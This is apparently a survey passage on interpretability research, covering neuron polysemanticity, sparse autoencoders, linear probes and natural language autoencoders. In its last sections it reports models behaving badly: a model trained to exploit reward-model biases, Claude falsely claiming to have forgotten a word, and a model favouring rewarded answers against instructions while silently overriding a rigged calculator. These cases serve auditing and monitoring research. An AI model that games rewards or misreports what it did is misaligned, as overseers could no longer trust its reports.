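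What counts as one job is also flexible. Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image model, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers came to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

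Tracking how a neuron develops gives better evidence than inventing a link between its inputs afterward, but a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. It is more useful to check whether later parts of the model treat the inputs alike. "Diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, so they could reasonably lead to the same predictions. It is harder to see why rapeseed and broccoli should. If later neurons had to separate them again, the neuron would be a mixture in practice, even if the way it developed made sense.

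Weak activations raise a similar problem. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as extensions of a single function. Using only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. But toy-model neurons with one large weight and several small ones would also pass that test. The percentages therefore can't rule out superposition unless the weak activations are unimportant.

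### How much do weak activations matter?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

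They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into modes. This defines a neuron's function better than checking whether the texts that activate it look similar, because two unrelated texts may lead to the same computation. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were still polysemantic.

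Finally, research agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model could

- tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy,
- simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone, and
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

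The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because most random text is about other topics. Passages on the same topic that don't activate the neuron would be harder to reject. The second test is stricter but covers only strong activations.

Tigges and colleagues also include baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. These baselines are essential because sparse autoencoders find readable features even in transformers with random weights. A small number of modes is evidence of something special about neurons only to the extent that random directions have more modes.

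inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew in the three other families of ordinary models, by between 1.4 and 6 times. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, 286,000 of them would be a lot to follow for one token.

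The original 92.2% figure also leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. After counting it, inneratom-ai found that the rule Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%. So most activations are still dispensable on average, but average loss is weak evidence about rare features, which the toy models are most likely to put in superposition.

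The neurons may seem more selective than they are because the router sends them only one kind of text. When inneratom-ai grouped tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective within each group. This explanation may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

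The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the results rest on and suggests testing nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, where unexpected behavior is more likely.

### What the neurons add to the output

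In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. This weakens one practical argument for learned features, but a circuit can involve few neurons even if each neuron also has unrelated functions on other inputs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested more directly whether neurons do unrelated things by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, passages about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", the name of the program and of the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts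 at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of neuron sharing. A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed direction, so if it served two unrelated features at the same pole, it would usually push the output toward both, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted effect. The result is weaker evidence about designs like that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron contributes a little to many outputs, because such a neuron might not appear to contribute any clear concept.

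Shone and Dunlap also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So the neurons can be interpretable even when no single one stores the fact.

Some critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that readable neurons would explain much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

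### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron were monosemantic, the residual stream could still have superposition. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 512 neurons write to a stream with 128 dimensions. If those neurons carry more than 128 distinct features, some of the features must overlap in the stream. Models with many layers have even more neurons per stream dimension. The largest GPT-2 has about 307,000 neurons and a stream with 1,600 dimensions.

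In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model but not among its neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression more. Another is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and the errors would probably not be worth correcting. This fits the toy models, where a nonlinearity removes small false signals. A neuron could read a feature from a residual stream in superposition, discard most of the interference, and still respond only to that feature.

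Linsefors also points out that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active MLP components than MLP neurons. If neurons were heavily shared, one might expect more components than neurons. But the decomposition covered only one small model and didn't fully meet its own standard, so it may have missed some of the computation.

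## What carried over to larger models, and what had to change?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scaled from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, where they still found readable features with predictable effects on the output. To scale them, researchers moved the SAEs to the residual stream, often replaced the L1 penalty, and used scaling laws to plan the training. SAEs have not produced the complete list of a model's features that researchers hoped for. Even the largest SAEs miss rare concepts and reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and a simple classifier often detects a known concept better than an SAE does.

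### Small models with several layers

In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues tested SAEs on ordinary language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used Pythia 70M, which has six layers, and Pythia 410M, which has 24. They mostly studied the residual stream, not the MLP neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues used simple SAEs. The main ones had twice as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and the encoder reused the decoder directions. This kind of encoder missed features in the three-direction example, but the researchers saw no loss of performance from it on the residual stream. They trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, compared with 8 billion for the one-layer transformer, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

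They scored features with an automated test like the one Bricken and colleagues ran with Claude 2, but GPT-4 wrote the explanations and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations on ten passages, half of them random. They compared the SAE features with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the activations are least normally distributed. This suits sparse features, because the sum of many small interference terms is roughly normal, while a sparse feature has rare large values.

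The SAE features scored much higher than all the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia 70M, but the advantage shrank in later layers. In the second-to-last layer they were about level with ICA, and in the last they were barely better than the alternatives. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five features in one dictionary ranged from 0.57, for a feature that fires mainly on the number 5, to −0.11.

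The weak results in late layers may be partly due to the test, which shows GPT-4 only the text that activates a feature. For example, one feature in the last layer promotes a closing parenthesis. It fires on dates, acronyms and other phrases inside parentheses, which have little in common except that a closing parenthesis comes next.

SAEs worked less well on MLP activations than on the residual stream. Many SAE features were more interpretable than the MLP neurons, but so many SAE units died that there were sometimes fewer live units than neurons. The residual stream's coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, even though some carry unusually large values.

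Cunningham and colleagues also tested how many features one has to edit to change a specific behavior. They gave Pythia 410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran it on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the activations of a chosen set F of features from that run into the original one:

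h′ = h + Σⱼ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ, summed over the features j in F

Here f′ⱼ is the feature's activation in the Vanessa sentence. An automated search ranked the features by how much each one moved the predictions toward those for the Vanessa sentence.

Editing SAE features brought the predictions as close to the target as editing PCA directions did, but with fewer and smaller edits. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity helps isolate the behavior. But the sparser dictionaries could not get as close to the target even with many edits. The formula leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so anything about Bob that the SAE fails to capture stays in the activation. The experiment covers only one simple task.

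### Millions of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. Weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million units, trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens.

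| | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream |
| Largest dictionary | 131,072 units | About 34 million | 16 million |
| Source of sparsity | L1 penalty | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Scaling laws | None | Guided training length and learning rate | Related error to dictionary size and sparsity |

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Using the residual stream also reduces a problem they call cross-layer superposition, where several layers together represent a feature and an SAE on one MLP would capture only part of it. They chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract features there.

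The scaling laws in Scaling Monosemanticity treat an SAE like any other network, with training compute proportional to the number of units times the number of training steps. The researchers trained many smaller SAEs, found the best split between units and steps for each compute budget, and extrapolated to larger budgets. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of units grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. This method assumes that the loss is a good measure of feature quality. In their experience a low loss went with interpretable features, but the synthetic tests show that an SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with the wrong directions.

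On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead units, those that didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary, with 34 million units, therefore had only about 12 million live ones.

### Do the old tests still work?

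*Scaling Monosemanticity* kept the main tests from the one-layer transformer, including checking a feature at every activation strength. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the proposed meaning for about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features. As before, strong activations almost always matched and weak ones were less specific. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Measuring how often a feature misses text that it should fire on is harder, and Templeton and colleagues could not do this rigorously. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

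Some features in larger models were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it seems to represent code errors in general.

The researchers then held this feature at chosen values, which is called steering. When they set it to three times its highest natural activation, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. They also steered with a feature for functions that add numbers. The model then treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and returned 3.

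These results are striking, but they rely on activations several times the natural maximum, which don't occur in ordinary use. Ablation tests a feature at its natural strength by removing it and measuring how the output changes. To complete the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', the model has to infer an emotion. Of all the active features, the two with the largest effect on choosing "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This is better evidence that the model uses these features as intermediate steps.

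Few of the features were copies of neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons on the automated test of explanations. Features split as they did in the one-layer model. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest.

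Gao and colleagues developed their own measures, which test whether an SAE recovers features the researchers expected to find, whether an explanation can predict when a unit fires, and whether ablating a unit affects only a few of the model's predictions. All three generally improved as the dictionaries grew, but absorption tends to get worse in wider dictionaries.

### Sparsity without shrinkage

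The Sonnet SAEs still had an L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage. In the earlier example, a feature with a value of 2 came out as 1.5. The TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues used avoid shrinkage by keeping the k largest activations instead of penalizing them all. The loss for a unit that stays active is then just (x − f)², which is lowest at f = x, so a value of 2 comes out as 2. The researcher also sets the number of active units directly, instead of adjusting a penalty until that number is right. One disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of active units, however simple or complicated it is.

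JumpReLU, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced for SAEs in 2024, lets the number vary. Each unit has its own threshold θ. If z is the encoder's output for a unit, its activation is

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU and an ordinary ReLU with a bias of −θ both set values below θ to zero. The ordinary ReLU also subtracts θ from every value above the threshold, while JumpReLU leaves those values unchanged.

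The penalty changes too, from L1 to L0. For a single unit, staying off costs x², while being active at the right value costs only the penalty λ. The unit should therefore be active whenever x is above √λ, and its activation should then be exactly x. With λ = 1, the two penalties give the following results:

| True value | Best activation with L1 | Best activation with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
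| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The value of 0.8 becomes zero under L0, so the SAE loses some weak activations in order to represent the strong ones accurately. Training is also harder, because L0 provides no useful gradient. The DeepMind researchers estimated one from the encoder outputs close to the threshold, since those would switch on or off if the threshold moved.

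TopK has a similar problem with dead units, because a unit that never makes the top k gets no gradient. OpenAI initialized each unit's encoder weights along its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct what the live units missed. These two methods replaced the resampling that Bricken and colleagues used. About 7% of the units in the GPT-4 dictionary ended up dead, compared with 65% in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

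Outsiders can't check most of this work on Claude and GPT-4 because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the models' weights, so open collections of SAEs have been very important. Gao and colleagues released their code and a set of SAEs for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and also includes transcoders and uses nested dictionaries. Many of the critical results described earlier, such as those on absorption and on partly random SAEs, come from experiments on Gemma 2.

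### Rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name streets in many of them. But in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the dictionary with 34 million units had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers studied what decides whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept's frequency in the training text mattered most. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the dictionary's number of live units. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. The rule held for all three dictionaries and was similar across the four categories.

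This implies that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live units. Training data probably has to grow in proportion to the number of units, since each concept must appear in it some minimum number of times. Compute is proportional to units times data, so it would grow with the square of the number of units. Going from 12 million live units to a billion, a factor of about 83, would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute.

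An SAE that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it by combining broader features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But such combinations are little help to someone who wants to find every place where a model represents a particular rare subject, such as one specific pathogen. Missing features also weaken the safety argument for a complete list of features, since a dangerous behavior may well depend on something rare.

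### What the reconstruction loses

Even for common concepts, the reconstruction isn't exact. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia 70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose from about 3.2 to 3.7.

The size of such an increase is hard to judge. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested measuring it by the training compute a model would need to reach the worse loss. By this estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI's result for its largest GPT-4 dictionary was similar, at about a tenth.

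A high loss recovered can hide a large drop in a model's performance. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which Bushnaq used, split a model's loss into a fixed floor and a part that falls with more compute. Under these laws, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss above the floor by only about 40%. If a model's loss is 0.3 above the floor, an SAE that adds just 0.13 therefore does about as much damage as cutting the training compute tenfold. If zeroing the layer would add 8, the same SAE has a loss recovered of more than 98%. Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda thought the claim was probably true but said it is difficult to find the right scaling curve for a model.

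The problem is worse when tracing a computation through several layers, since each layer needs its own SAE and the errors can add up. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't seem to remove its main source. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same pieces of text as small ones. If the small SAEs were missing only rare features, a larger dictionary should have fixed many of those cases.

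### Are the features better than a simple probe?

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. It needs labeled examples of a concept but not a dictionary, so it is the obvious baseline for detecting something known in advance.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* includes a small comparison that favors the SAE over probes. For a few concepts, the researchers built a probe by subtracting the average activations on negative examples from those on positive examples, using the same few prompts that had led them to the SAE feature. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activates them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. However, a few prompts are very little data for training a probe.

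Larger comparisons were less favorable to SAEs. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which an SAE might help, such as few examples, mislabeled data, or test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets. But adding them to the available methods, then picking the method that did best on held-out data, did not consistently improve results.

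Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on. A classifier using a single SAE feature did clearly worse. Classifiers using several features did better on familiar kinds of requests but still generalized less well to new ones. Training the SAE on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

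One reason to expect this is that an ordinary probe can use everything in the activations, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Another is that the probe's direction is fitted to the concept in question, whereas the SAE may have split that concept into many features or absorbed part of it into other features.

SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. For example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflict was active. When they raised this feature's activation to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget. To find this with a probe, they would have had to think of internal conflict beforehand.

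Probes can also build in a wrong assumption. Researchers studying a model trained on Othello first looked for whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the model represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training an SAE doesn't require choosing between these in advance, although someone still has to interpret its features.

### What researchers use SAEs for in 2026

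DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs after the negative results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues describe a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models, by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has shifted substantially over the past year toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people catch less by reading their output. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved, and the team has to find out why. Both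 tasks require looking inside a model, but not a complete list of its features.

SAEs remain useful for this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can use these features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or include them in attribution graphs. This partly avoids the problem with probes, because researchers get the concept from the SAE.

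The main difficulty is the number of feature activations. If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply has 100,000 activations to look through, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages, which reduces the same reply to about 100 active features.

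In one test, the open model Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten candidates, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because the ordinary features often include specific words from the text. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

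### Replacing the dictionary with English

The other approach is to drop the fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of active units with a paragraph of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both built from the model under study:

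1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation vector.

Training minimizes the average of |h − ĥ|², as for an SAE, but here ĥ is computed from a description in ordinary words. The reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that its raw activation would reflect a prompt containing a description, not the original text, so a learned linear map and offset convert it into the reconstruction ĥ.

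Copies of the model produced nonsense without further training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, raised this to between 60% and 80%. The Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65%, but the models, layers and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

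Descriptions in words may capture rare concepts better than an SAE's dictionary does. An SAE needs a separate unit for each concept, or a combination of broader units that happens to fit, while a language model can describe something it has rarely seen by combining common words. The descriptions also don't have to be interpreted in a separate step.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English request in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

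They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the output. In a prompt that asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones, Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers led to a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

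The biggest weakness is that the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred on several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model "suspects a test". Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor identify the activation, even if they don't correctly explain what the model is doing.

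A language model that read the full text could also answer many of the questions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to evaluate NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore looks for knowledge that a model has but can't or won't state. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. The paper asks the model for the writer's native language in 32 ways, to check that asking isn't enough to get the answer.

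The most direct comparison of NLAs with SAEs is an auditing exercise. Researchers had secretly trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias favored chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the model's underlying motive. The agent sometimes succeeded with an NLA, even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

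However, the SAE was trained on general text that never mentioned these biases, whereas the NLA began as a copy of the altered model and so already had some knowledge of them in its weights. This setup is realistic, since an auditor could do the same with a real model, but it makes it harder to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from knowledge already in the verbalizer's weights. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

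Researchers can check one method's findings against another's. When a rigged calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph built from learned features supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question.

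Anthropic is also developing the Jacobian lens, which uses a single matrix to read out concepts from a layer. The matrix averages, over many positions in text, how small changes at one point in the model affect later points. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version that mostly discards the positions where this estimate is too noisy. The lens outputs tokens, so it needs no learned dictionary, but a concept without its own token may be harder to read.
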